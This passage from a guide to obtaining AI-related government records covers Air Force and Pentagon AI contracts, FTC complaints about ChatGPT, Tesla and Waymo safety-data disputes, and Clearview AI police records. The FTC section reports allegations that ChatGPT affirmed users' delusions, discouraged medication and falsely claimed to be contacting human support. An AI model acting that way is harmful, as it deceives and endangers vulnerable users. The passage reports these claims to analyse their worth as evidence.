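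Under Air Force rules for a 2024 round of that program, the government publishes the technical abstract and expected benefits of every winning proposal and warns companies not to include secrets in them. If the same rule applied to Ask Sage's award, a short account of the project should already be public, and the laboratory could not call that account confidential.

The Air Force's search for records may be easier to challenge than its redactions. It spent $109,490, so it presumably has a signed contract and payment records, yet 404 Media described receiving only the presentation. An administrative appeal could point this out. A new request could ask for the final report by name, since the original request for "procurement records" might not cover it. The report may also contain Ask Sage's confidential information, but its general findings on whether the product suited Air Force staff would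 be harder to withhold.

The Air Force has released more about other AI purchases. 404 Media's *The Air Force Bought a Surveillance-Focused AI Chatbot* used internal Air Force documents to identify Spectronn as the supplier in a $1.2 million deal for a test chatbot that answers questions about surveillance imagery. Surveillance imagery is a more sensitive subject than help with purchasing, so sensitivity alone does not explain the treatment of the Ask Sage presentation.

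### The Pentagon's disputed contract with OpenAI

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept requested the agreements and had to sue to get records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on those records to describe the military's close relationship with all four companies.

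Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), published the same day, drew on a document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal is when a model does not carry out a request, such as one for help planning an attack. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, took the phrase to mean few or no safeguards.

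OpenAI replied that it had never agreed to such language and that the document looked like an early draft from the Pentagon. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that a Pentagon lawyer first confirmed the document and then withdrew the confirmation, and that another official suggested someone had confused the released records with signed agreements. The Pentagon said the phrase was not in any active contract, a narrower denial than OpenAI's because it leaves out contracts that have ended.

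The Intercept had asked for completed agreements. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon sent the wrong document. That document is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI accepted. A complete signed copy would show whether OpenAI is right, but OpenAI has not published one. A later agreement extended OpenAI's services to classified networks and still referred to models built for particular missions. The Pentagon redacted large parts of it.

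The apparent mistake also suggests requesting every draft that officials exchanged with the company, which could show which side proposed each restriction and which side gave way. As with xAI's messages to OMB, Exemption 5 would not normally cover these drafts, though Exemption 4 might cover the company's comments.

### From an award number to a request

Every federal contract has an award number, which a requester can copy from the spending data. In Ask Sage's Army contract, W9128Z25DA001, the first six characters identify the buying office, "25" is the fiscal year and "D" marks a contract under which the government places orders over time. A requester can use the number to work out which office to write to, and FOIA staff can use it to find the contract file.

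Cox's short request, *Air Force on Scale AI FA864921P0899*, names one award to Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. It lists the documents wanted, including the contract, invoices, bids, statements of work and any justification for limiting competition. The Air Force has been slow to answer even this precise request. Its reply was due on December 26, 2024, and it later gave an estimated date of June 5, 2025. It has sent an interim response letter, but MuckRock still lists the request as awaiting a response.

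EPIC (2026) also started from federal contracting data. On July 15, it requested records from the Department of Agriculture about two Palantir contracts, together worth about $28 million, for detecting fraud in food assistance. The request covers the contracts, related analyses and communications, so a full response may take much longer than one for the contracts alone.

A separate request is usually better for the signed contract, its statement of work, its amendments and whatever the supplier delivered. FOIA lets agencies put simple requests in a faster queue, and a search of senior officials' emails is rarely simple. The contract request is also better without a start date. American Oversight's March 2025 start date applied to every part of its request, so an agency could have used it to leave out an older contract that was still in force.

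A requester who searches spending data only for the developer's name can miss contracts, because agencies often buy AI through resellers such as Carahsoft, and the award then appears under the reseller's name. The developer's terms of use may be in a separate document that the reseller's contract only cites, so requesters should ask for those terms explicitly.

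## Consumer complaints about ChatGPT at the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, receives complaints from AI companies' customers. It stores them in Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement bodies search for patterns of fraud. In 2025 several news organizations used FOIA to get the complaints about ChatGPT and other chatbots.

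### The 2025 requests

On August 14, 2025, the FTC received a request from Caroline Haskins of WIRED for all complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, with or without a space in the name. The request appears in the FTC's *Closed FOIA Requests* (2026), a log of requests the agency finished from September 1, 2025 onward. In October 2025, Haskins reported in WIRED that the FTC had sent 200 complaints, dated January 25, 2023 to August 12, 2025. Most concerned ordinary problems, such as canceling a subscription, but seven alleged that ChatGPT had caused severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. The log doesn't list closing dates, but the FTC finished the request no earlier than September 1 and by the time the article was published, so it took between 18 days and about ten weeks.

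Gizmodo had published a similar release in August. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reported that the FTC had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in the past year. FedScoop's request reached the FTC on September 3 and covered five AI companies. According to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, the release contained about 200 complaints, and FedScoop (2025) posted them the same month. The Washington Post then sent six requests, one for each of six companies. The log lists these exemptions:

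| Requester | Received in 2025 | Complaints requested | Grounds cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED (Haskins) | August 14 | Any mention of ChatGPT | Exemption 6 |
| WIRED (Rogers) | August 29 | Chatbots and suicide or self-harm, since March 1 | Exemptions 6, 7(A) and 7(E); Glomar |
| Gizmodo | September 2 | Claude and Gemini, since July 28, 2024 | Exemption 6 |
| Gizmodo | September 3 | ChatGPT, January 25 to July 28, 2024 | Exemptions 3 and 6 |
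| FedScoop | September 3 | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Perplexity, since 2021 | Exemptions 3 and 6 |
| Washington Post | September 22 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI chatbots, since 2024 | Exemption 6; also 3, except for Microsoft |

The 200 complaints WIRED received may not be all the FTC had. Gizmodo offered in its requests to accept the most recent 200 if there were more, as did people requesting complaints about other industries, so the FTC may encourage that limit. FedScoop also received about 200, although it asked about more companies over a longer period. Either the FTC ran the two searches differently or it released only a sample in at least one case.

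### What people alleged

The most serious complaints that Gizmodo published describe people becoming delusional. In March 2025 a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. A person in Virginia in their early sixties described weeks of stories about murder investigations and assassination plots against them, which ChatGPT had sometimes confirmed as real. This person had gone more than 24 hours without sleep out of fear.

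According to one complaint, a user in Washington State asked ChatGPT for reassurance about their sanity. It spent most of an hour affirming that the user was not hallucinating, then told them that its assurances might have been hallucinations. A chronically ill user in Pennsylvania wrote that ChatGPT claimed to be contacting human support staff every hour when it had contacted nobody, and that their blood pressure rose while they waited.

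None of the complaints in Gizmodo's article describes self-harm. Reece Rogers's request for WIRED focused on that subject, but there is no known public account of what it produced.

The complaints that FedScoop obtained also cover products besides ChatGPT. Claude subscribers objected to usage limits, and one person said Grok had spread an antisemitic libel. After OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, a user who had relied on it for emotional support reported shaking uncontrollably and needing a psychiatrist to adjust their medication. Many others complained about billing, lost files or unanswered customer service requests.

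### Why the FTC could release them quickly

The FTC keeps these complaints in one database, so its staff can search by company or keyword instead of asking dozens of officials to check their email. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* states that the Office of General Counsel processes every FOIA request the agency receives.

The complaints are also easier to obtain because they come from consumers. They rarely contain a company's confidential information, so the FTC has little reason to notify OpenAI and wait for its objections, and OpenAI would have little basis for a reverse suit. They also don't contain internal debate that Exemption 5 might protect.

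Exemption 6 protects personal privacy. In the file FedScoop posted, the FTC replaced names, case numbers and links with a short code and left most of the text readable. It withheld one entry completely under section 21(f) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. That section mainly protects investigations, but it also covers some complaints from foreign sources, including those sent through a reporting site that foreign agencies help to run. The FTC probably withheld the entry because it came from such a source. A complaint isn't withheld just because the person who sent it lives abroad, since the release includes complaints from Taiwan and Europe.

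Many entries in the file are cut off at the edge of the page, which suggests that the file was printed from a spreadsheet. A requester can try to avoid this by asking for the spreadsheet itself, since FOIA requires an agency to provide records in the requested format if it can readily do so.

### What a complaint can prove

A complaint proves that someone told the government something on a certain date. The Utah complaint shows that by March 2025 the FTC had a report of a chatbot discouraging a delusional person from taking medication, which helps establish how early regulators had warning. It does not show that OpenAI knew, since the mother wrote that she could not find a phone number for the company.

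A complaint doesn't prove that the events it describes happened. Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed the details needed to trace them. The FTC also removed links from FedScoop's file, including some that complainants said led to their conversations with ChatGPT. A full conversation would be much better evidence than a summary by an upset user, but it could identify the user.

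Some complaints name the wrong company, so counting them accurately requires reading them. One person in the release lost 8,571 (the currency sign is missing) to a fake job reviewing hotels on a website with "openai" in its address. FedScoop noted that others had confused cryptocurrency services with xAI.

Another problem is that several people offered ChatGPT's own confessions as proof of misconduct by OpenAI. One wrote that three versions of the model had confirmed the theft of their ideas, and another that ChatGPT had admitted ignoring their privacy settings. A chatbot can produce a confession because the user keeps pressing for one, and it usually has no access to the company's internal records. The confession is evidence of how the model behaves, which may be a reason for concern, but it is very weak evidence of what OpenAI did. Some of the complaints also read as though a chatbot helped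 write them, including the one from Washington State, which describes itself as testimony "from within the system itself".

Complaints are more useful when they include details an outsider can check. One consumer objected that OpenAI had let search engines index shared conversations in the summer of 2025, then dropped the feature after public criticism. A reporter could compare that account with OpenAI's announcements and archived web pages. Several similar complaints after a product change, such as the removal of GPT-4o, are also a good reason to investigate, even if nobody can confirm any single account.

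The complaints can also lead to witnesses and other records. The FTC can contact complainants directly, but a journalist who sees only the redacted text has to work from clues, such as a complainant's mention of cases before the Irish and Norwegian data protection authorities. Tracing someone this way requires care when the complaint describes a mental health crisis, because the person may not expect or want a call.

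The releases cannot show how common any of these harms are. Gizmodo reported the 93 complaints it obtained alongside OpenAI's figure of about 700 million weekly users, but dividing one by the other would not give a rate of harm. Most people who have a bad experience never write to the FTC, and some people with delusions may not recognize them. Press coverage can also prompt a surge in complaints. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a company with more users or worse customer service will attract more complaints even if its model is no more dangerous. Adding the releases together would count some complaints twice.

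The FTC does not answer each complaint. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to help decide what to investigate, but did not say whether it was using any to investigate a particular AI service.

### Files from open investigations

The FTC is much less open about its own investigations. Fortune's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC over whether it violated consumer protection* (2023) reported on one into the use of public data and the publication of false information. The public learned what the FTC had asked because The Washington Post obtained and published the agency's demand to OpenAI. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a new consumer protection inquiry, according to CBS News. The subpoenas reportedly cover safety incidents and safeguards, so the companies' answers could be far more informative than any complaint.

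Two rules protect those answers. The first is Exemption 7(A), which covers interference with enforcement proceedings. Courts let an agency justify withholding records under it by category instead of document by document. The FTC could argue, for instance, that releasing interview notes would show a company which witnesses the agency's staff had found.

The second rule, section 21(f), covers material that a company gives the FTC during an investigation into whether someone broke the law, either under a subpoena or similar order or voluntarily in place of one. In 1994, a federal appeals court in New York accepted that the section qualifies under Exemption 3. If OpenAI gives the FTC an incident report under a subpoena, the FTC can therefore withhold its copy even if the report contains nothing a competitor could use. Another agency that obtained the same report separately could not rely on this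 rule.

The FTC can cite Exemption 7(A) even after its own work on a case ends. In January 2025, the agency referred a complaint about Snap's use of AI with minors to the Justice Department. When someone requested the complaint that September, the FTC cited Exemptions 5 and 7(A), and it cited both again on appeal, according to its log.

The FTC often gives a Glomar response to requests about investigations of a named company. Its reply to Rogers is harder to explain because the request, as described in the log, was only for complaints. Rogers may have asked for more in the full letter, or some of the complaints may have been part of an active investigation. The FTC would have difficulty giving a Glomar response about the 2026 inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic because it has confirmed that the inquiry exists.

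Some FTC inquiries are industry studies rather than law enforcement investigations. On September 11, 2025, the agency announced a study of companion chatbots under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions. Section 21(f) should not cover the answers if the purpose is only to study an industry. The companies could still rely on Exemption 4 and on section 6(f), which bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The log supports this reading. When someone requested the consulting firm McKinsey's answers in a similar study of pricing, the FTC cited section 6(f) and Exemptions 4, 5 and 6, but not section 21(f) or Exemption 7(A).

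### What becomes available when an inquiry closes

Once an investigation ends and no related case is expected, Exemption 7(A) no longer applies. HireVue, which sells AI tools for assessing job applicants, may be an example. In September 2025 a law firm requested the FTC's entire investigation file on the company, including the documents HireVue had supplied. The FTC cited only Exemptions 5 and 6, which suggests the investigation was over. More surprisingly, the FTC did not cite section 21(f), but the log does not show what the FTC released or whether that included HireVue's documents.

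A request about OpenAI had a less clear result. In March 2025, Wayne asked the FTC for the file of an investigation into anticompetitive practices by the company (*FTC Investigation of OpenAI*). According to the FTC's *Closed FOIA Requests* (2025), the agency took at least 80 days, cited only Exemption 6 and marked some records as not responsive. This does not establish that the FTC released its file on OpenAI. The investigation known from 2023 concerned consumer protection, so the FTC may have found few records that matched a request about competition.

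The confidentiality protection in Section 21(f) has no end date, so a company's answers to a subpoena can stay secret after the case closes. If the FTC sues or settles, it normally publishes its allegations and any final order, and exhibits may become public in court. But reports that a company submits later under a settlement can be hard to get. When a journalist requested the privacy assessments that Snap had to submit under a 2014 settlement, the FTC cited Exemption 4 and two confidentiality provisions of the FTC Act.

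Records that FTC staff wrote are a better target for requests, except for the advice that Exemption 5 protects. Section 21(f) does not cover the 2026 subpoenas, because the FTC wrote them. After the inquiry closes, a requester could ask for the subpoenas first, because their questions may show which safety incidents the FTC already knew about.

Requests for consumer complaints should be filed separately from requests for other FTC records. In November 2023, *OpenAI Security Practices* (Heeter, 2023) asked the FTC for incident reports, consumer complaints and investigation reports about OpenAI in a single letter. Such a request combines records the FTC can release within weeks with records whose existence it may refuse to confirm.

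## Safety records on Tesla and Waymo driving systems

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, requires carmakers to report many crashes that happen with their driving systems switched on, whereas consumer complaints to the FTC about chatbots are voluntary. NHTSA publishes most of what carmakers send. At Tesla's request, it withholds the parts that would best explain the company's crashes, and The Washington Post sued to get them. In California, the robotaxi company Waymo sued to stop a state agency from releasing Waymo's permit application.

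### What companies must report

In June 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report crashes above a certain severity if a driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a human must supervise, and automated systems such as Waymo's, which can drive without supervision. Companies report the date, place, road, weather, speed, injuries and damage on a standard form, and NHTSA posts the answers as spreadsheets.

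NHTSA redacts three fields if the company claims they are confidential: the hardware and software version of the driving system, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions, such as road types and weather, for which the company designed the system). Tesla has claimed confidentiality for all three. Researchers cannot check whether an update fixed a problem without the version, and it is hard to tell without the other two fields whether the system failed in conditions it was designed for or the driver was using it outside them.

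Other companies have been less secretive. Waymo's accounts of its crashes were generally readable in the data NHTSA published during 2025. This is some evidence that a company can publish such accounts and stay in business, although Waymo may be willing to do so because many of its accounts describe another driver hitting a stationary Waymo car.

NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025. The order's third amendment was part of a framework for automated vehicles, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had announced the framework in April, and it aimed to remove unnecessary regulation. The amendment took effect on June 16 and gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, or a minor crash involving an automated system if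 it caused less than $1,000 of property damage.

These changes affect public access more than a redaction does. A requester can challenge a redacted field in court, but if a company never has to report a crash, NHTSA may have no record to release. The changes also make it risky to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025, since a drop could reflect the new rules.

Even mandatory crash reports can arrive late. On September 25, 2025, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had opened an audit because many reports concerned crashes from several months earlier or more. Tesla blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. NHTSA was still following up on individual reports in 2026. On March 3, it requested data on eight reported incidents, and on March 9 Tesla asked it to keep marked portions of that data secret in a *Request for Confidential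 Treatment* (2026). NHTSA posts letters like these in its online investigation files, so anyone can read Tesla's case for secrecy without filing a FOIA request, but not the material Tesla wants to protect.

### The Washington Post's lawsuit

After a Florida driver died in 2016 while using Autopilot, NHTSA reported that crash rates in Tesla cars had dropped once the company added a steering feature called Autosteer. According to Salon (2019), a researcher named Randy Whitfield requested the underlying data, NHTSA refused, and he sued successfully. The data lacked complete mileage figures for most of the cars. For those with complete figures, Whitfield calculated that the crash rate had risen.

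The Post sued on May 9, 2024, and the court assigned the case to Judge Tanya Chutkan the next day, according to the docket on Law360. The newspaper wanted the information NHTSA had removed from Tesla's crash reports. NHTSA relied on Exemption 4, and Tesla joined the case to defend the redactions.

Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, as The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* reports. Its filing listed many potential harms, including that competitors might learn how its technology works, or identify the strengths and weaknesses of its features and use that knowledge to improve their own. The electric vehicle news site Electrek summarized the argument as a fear that rivals would learn which versions crash more often.

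The Post replied that Tesla cannot keep the version private, because drivers can look it up in their own cars. This is a good answer to any claim that the version numbers themselves are secret, but a weaker one to Tesla's main point, because knowing the version in one car does not reveal which versions were running in hundreds of crashes.

Tesla probably overstates what a competitor could learn. A list of crashes by software version does not contain the software or show how to write it. A competitor also could not calculate crash rates from the list without knowing how many miles drivers covered with each version. The public would face the same limit, but a researcher could at least see whether a particular type of crash continued after an update meant to prevent it.

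Less convincingly, Tesla warned in its correspondence over the audit that "nefarious actors" could use marked information to smear its brand. Exemption 4 does not protect companies from embarrassment. Tesla also wrote that NHTSA had given it "at least some assurances" of confidentiality, which matters more because the Supreme Court's 2019 test takes such assurances into account.

The judge ruled mostly in favor of Tesla and NHTSA. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (April 6, 2026) states that the version data and crash narratives qualified as confidential because disclosure would cause competitive harm. However, the judge could not conclude that NHTSA had shown harm from releasing the data on operational design domains.

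The distinction makes sense because a rival would gain little from knowing whether a car was inside its domain. The answer is close to a yes or no, and Tesla's manuals already tell drivers where they should use its systems. The public could gain more. Federal crash investigators have criticized Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot in conditions it was not designed for, and this field would help show how often such use ends in a reported crash.

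The partial judgment did not necessarily mean immediate release, because a judge who finds an agency's explanation inadequate can let it submit a better one. No later ruling is publicly known. By the April report, the lawsuit had lasted almost 23 months and had resolved the dispute over two of the three fields, both against the newspaper.

Another requester lost a similar dispute in September 2025. The Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarizes Judge Dabney Friedrich's ruling on other Tesla records at NHTSA. Greenspan did not dispute that Tesla kept the information private or that NHTSA had promised to do the same, but he argued that news stories and leaks had revealed similar information. That was not enough, because a requester must point to the same information in a permanent public record. The case number dates from 2022, so Greenspan had waited more than three years for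 the ruling.

### Waymo's suit against California

The Waymo dispute concerned information the company gave a regulator before its cars went into service. In early 2021, Waymo applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy autonomous vehicles on public streets. It marked parts of the application confidential and later did the same with its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions.

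Someone then requested the application and the follow-up answers under the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom of information law. News reports and the court's ruling do not identify the requester. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022) sets out what happened next:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2021 | The DMV tells Waymo about the request. Waymo later supplies a redacted copy. |
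| January 3, 2022 | The DMV tells Waymo that the requester has challenged some redactions. |
| January 20 | Waymo agrees to release some of the hidden text. |
| January 31 | The judge temporarily blocks release of the rest. |
| February 14 | The DMV tells the court that it does not oppose a longer order. |
| February 22 | The court hearing is due, and the judge's tentative ruling favors Waymo. |

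Waymo had sued on January 21, after the DMV warned that it would release everything unredacted unless a court stopped it. According to a Los Angeles Times article reprinted as GovTech's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, Waymo wanted to hide:

- how it planned to handle emergencies involving driverless cars
- what it would do if a car drove itself somewhere it was not supposed to go
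- the limits on its cars' ability to handle San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills
- descriptions of crashes involving its driverless cars

Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret* reports that the withheld information also included the company's analysis of collisions and the handover of control to a human driver. The copy the requester received also concealed some of the DMV's questions. A question can reveal part of its answer, but it is hard to see how a regulator's question could itself be Waymo's trade secret.

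Waymo told the court that competitors would learn about the design and operation of its cars. It also predicted a "chilling effect across the industry", in which companies would hesitate to invest in California if the state released their secrets. This second argument is not very persuasive, since a company needs a permit to put driverless cars on the state's roads and has to answer the DMV's questions to get one.

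California's Evidence Code lets companies keep trade secrets private unless secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". Judge Shelleyanne Chang relied on Waymo's detailed sworn statements and found no evidence of fraud or injustice. She rated Waymo's chance of winning as "very high". She also found that release would do Waymo great harm, while nobody had shown that waiting would harm the DMV or the requester. She therefore granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked release until a full decision.

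The DMV did not oppose the order, and the requester never appeared. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) called this lack of opposition an apparent key factor in the outcome. An opponent could have argued that it is an injustice to keep emergency plans secret from people who share the streets with the cars, an argument that federal requesters cannot make under Exemption 4. An opponent could also have asked the judge to examine each passage separately, which her short ruling does not do.

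This makes the case less important as law than the coverage suggested. Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets* described the ruling as the end of the legal battle and suggested that it could affect how other companies handle trade secrets. But O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022), a law firm's article, notes that a court could still find after further proceedings that the information was not a trade secret. No final ruling on the disputed passages is publicly known. A California trial judge's decision also does not bind other judges. The case's value to companies is practical, because Waymo obtained an injunction 32 days after filing without having to overcome opposition.

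### From notice to lawsuit

Federal agencies follow much the same sequence as California did. A 1987 executive order requires them to warn a company when they may have to release information that it has marked confidential, and to give it time to object. NHTSA also has its own rules, under which a company must justify its claim to confidentiality when it hands over the information. The cost moves between the parties as the dispute continues:

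| Step | What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The company marks passages and explains why they are confidential. | The company |
| Notice | The agency tells the company about a request. | The agency, in staff time, and the requester, in delay |
| Objection | The company argues for redactions. | The company |
| Decision | The agency decides what to withhold. | The agency |
| Requester's suit | The requester sues the agency, and the company may join. | The requester, who may recover legal fees from the agency after winning, and taxpayers |
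| Reverse suit | The company sues the agency, and the requester may join. | The company, taxpayers if the agency fights, and a requester who wants to be heard |

Objecting to a record's release costs a large company very little compared with a lawsuit. If the agency accepts the objection, the requester has to sue, as the Post did. Tesla never needed to file a reverse suit to block release of the crash data because NHTSA agreed with it. Tesla could instead join the Post's existing lawsuit, with government lawyers arguing on the same side.

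If the agency rejects the objection, it must explain why and notify the company before release, so the company can sue. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that FOIA gives companies no right to block disclosure, because the exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. A company must instead argue that release would violate another law, usually the Trade Secrets Act.

In theory, the requester has the easier lawsuit, because the judge considers a FOIA case afresh. In a reverse suit, the judge normally reviews only the material the agency had when it made its decision and asks whether that decision was lawful and reasonable. A company therefore has good reason to include its best evidence in its first objection, since it may not be able to add more later.

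In practice, delay reduces the requester's advantage. The records usually stay secret during either kind of suit, so a company can lose and still keep them hidden until they are out of date.

In the Waymo case, the DMV told the company to get a court order, then declined to defend its own plan to release the records. The American Prospect reported that this neutrality left a private citizen to take on a company worth $30 billion. It also quoted David Loy, legal director of the First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, as saying the law clearly intends "that the release of records should not be delayed".

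The DMV may have wanted a judge to decide a difficult question, but California's fee rules also encourage agencies to do what it did. An agency that wrongly withholds a record must pay the legal fees of a requester who sues and wins. If the agency agrees to release the record and the company sues, the agency largely avoids that risk. In 2018 a state appeals court refused to make a city pay a newspaper's fees under the Public Records Act after the newspaper helped defeat a reverse suit. A requester in that position can seek fees from the party that sued under a different law, but is not guaranteed to get them.

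The unidentified person who wanted Waymo's application would therefore have had to hire a lawyer, give up anonymity and oppose an Alphabet company, with no certainty of recovering the cost. It is not surprising that nobody came to court. A requester with less money could still have written to the DMV to argue for releasing specific passages, such as the DMV's own questions, and asked it to defend the release of at least those.

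### How far the comparison extends to AI models

Most federal testing of general-purpose AI models is voluntary, so NIST can claim that releasing a test report would discourage developers from supplying models, a harm that courts in Washington recognize. NHTSA cannot make that argument, because carmakers must file crash reports whether or not the agency publishes them. The dispute over Tesla's data therefore had to focus on whether releasing it would help competitors.

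The standard form also helps requesters. Everyone in the Post's case knew which three fields were missing, and the judge could reach a different conclusion about one of them. Someone who asks NIST for a model evaluation doesn't know what sections it contains until the agency releases part of it or describes it in court. If NIST withheld the whole report, the requester would have to argue about passages without knowing that they exist.

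Compulsory reporting does not guarantee public access. If a federal agency required AI developers to report serious incidents on a similar form, it would probably ask which version of the model was involved, whether the customer was using it as the developer intended, and what happened. A judge who followed the April 2026 ruling could let the agency withhold the version and the account of what happened. The public would still know that a company's model had been involved in an incident.

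Waymo's application is closer to the safety documents that AI developers write before they release a model, because both describe in the company's own words what could go wrong and how the company would respond. California required the application but withheld the disputed parts from the requester. A company can defend long technical explanations as trade secrets more easily than a date or a yes-or-no answer, so requesters can expect a harder dispute over safety plans than over incident records.

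Car crashes are also easier to investigate than harmful chatbot conversations, for reasons unrelated to records law. A crash happens in a particular place and often leaves a police report, witnesses and a damaged vehicle. California separately publishes collision reports for autonomous vehicles. A reporter can match these sources to an entry in NHTSA's spreadsheet and sometimes reconstruct what the agency redacted. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the user and the developer may have the only copies of the conversation.

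Even good incident data can make a carmaker with better monitoring appear more dangerous, because some carmakers receive crash data automatically over the air and others rely on customers to report crashes. The same would be true of an AI developer that looked harder for misuse.

An agency can avoid some of these disputes when it designs the form. NHTSA's order invited companies to claim confidentiality for the three fields, which helps them show that they received an assurance of privacy. If an agency instead told AI developers in advance that it would publish the model version and a short description of each incident, the developers would have difficulty claiming later that those answers were confidential. They could still put technical details in a separate attachment and ask the agency to protect it.

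## Police records that revealed Clearview AI

Waymo needed only one court order to block the release of its permit application, because the request went to a single California agency. A company that sells to hundreds of local police departments has a harder time keeping its records secret, because each department holds similar documents. In 2019, records requests to local police uncovered Clearview AI, a New York company that had copied billions of photos from websites without permission to build a facial recognition app. An officer could upload a picture of a stranger and see where else on the internet that face appeared. The company sold the app to police but kept it secret from the public, and its website did not mention facial recognition.

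### A request that did not name the company

Open the Government, a coalition that campaigns for transparency, worked with MuckRock to ask the country's largest police departments how they used facial recognition. MuckRock's *Police Surveillance* puts the number of requests at more than 112. Freddy Martinez, a policy analyst at Open the Government, wrote to the Atlanta police on July 2, 2019, under Georgia's Open Records Act.

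The request, *Facial Recognition* (Martinez, 2019), named three suppliers of the technology, not including Clearview, but also covered any other supplier the department was using or considering. It asked for contracts, invoices, policies, training records, accuracy tests and all marketing materials, "unsolicited, requested, or otherwise". A request based on a known contract number could not have uncovered Clearview, because nobody was looking for the company.

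Martinez's letter cited a legal limit of three business days, but the department took 129 days. It did not answer several automatic reminders, then sent the request to its press office, so Martinez had to explain that he wanted records, not a comment. The records arrived on November 8.

The delay was lucky, because a punctual reply in early July would have included neither of two important documents. One of the most informative Atlanta records dates from August 2019, and the department signed its agreement with Clearview in September. Requests are worth repeating after a few months, even if the first answer was complete, because new records may exist by then.

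### The memo, the flyer and the price

The release included an advertisement Clearview had sent to the Atlanta police and a legal memo headed "Privileged & Confidential", as Kashmir Hill of The New York Times later said at UVA Law. Paul Clement, who had been the federal government's top Supreme Court lawyer under President George W. Bush, wrote the memo for Clearview. He reported that more than 200 law enforcement agencies were using the app and that he and his colleagues had tried it. He concluded that police who used the app as intended did not violate the Constitution or existing state privacy laws.

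A source sent Hill the memo in November 2019. In *'I'd never seen such an audacious attack on anonymity before'*, Hill says she had not heard of the company before and doubted that the app could do what Clearview claimed. Her article appeared on January 18, 2020, about ten weeks after Atlanta released the records. MuckRock's *This week's FOIA Roundup* credits the records with inspiring the Times investigation.

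BuzzFeed News made its own records requests and reported that Atlanta had paid $6,000 for three one-year licenses. One rival had bid $42,000, and another had offered a five-year contract at $75,000 a year. In sales material sent to Atlanta, Clearview claimed that it found the right match 98.6% of the time on a public test called MegaFace, well ahead of Google. The published MegaFace results did not include Clearview, and a representative of the test said that nobody there had validated the figure. Clearview had also told police across the country that its app had identified a terrorism suspect in the New York subway, which the New York police denied.

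Sales material is therefore very good evidence of what a company told its customers, even though it is poor evidence of how well the product works. A reporter can check the company's claims with other people.

### Records, interviews and leaks

Later accounts of Clearview often mix facts from very different sources. MuckRock describes records released by Gainesville, Florida; Clifton, New Jersey; and Atlanta. Someone had already stolen Clearview's client list when EPIC (2020) sent requests to several federal agencies that March. Separately, an unnamed source gave BuzzFeed News data on searches run with the app between 2018 and February 2020.

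| Finding | How it came out |
|---|---|
| Clearview had scraped billions of photos, and more than 200 agencies used the app | Records from Atlanta |
| Officers liked being able to search for people in the field without telling them | Emails from Clifton police |
| More than 600 agencies used the app, which found a match up to 75% of the time | Clearview's statements to the Times |
| Officers thought the app worked better than their states' systems | Hill's interviews |
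| Clearview got an alert when officers searched for Hill's face, and told them not to talk to her | Hill's reporting |
| Clients included more than 2,200 public agencies and companies in 27 countries | Stolen client list |
| People at 1,803 public agencies ran almost 340,000 searches | Data from an unnamed source |
| Clearview encouraged officers to "run wild" with free trials | More than 140 records requests by BuzzFeed News |

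The leaked search data also showed that records requests can miss information because agencies may not know which tools their employees use. BuzzFeed News contacted every agency in the data, and 69 denied that their employees had used Clearview before looking further and finding that they had. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers could not sign up for such a tool on their own, but some had.

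A free trial may produce no contract or invoice, so a records officer who checks only the purchasing files can truthfully report having nothing to release. The evidence is more likely to be in officers' email. *To learn how police use facial recognition* (Pegoraro, 2020) reports that Martinez found a related problem in the first 100 requests. Most departments rented a system or used one through another agency, so they could accurately say no when asked whether they owned one.

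### Why so many copies mattered

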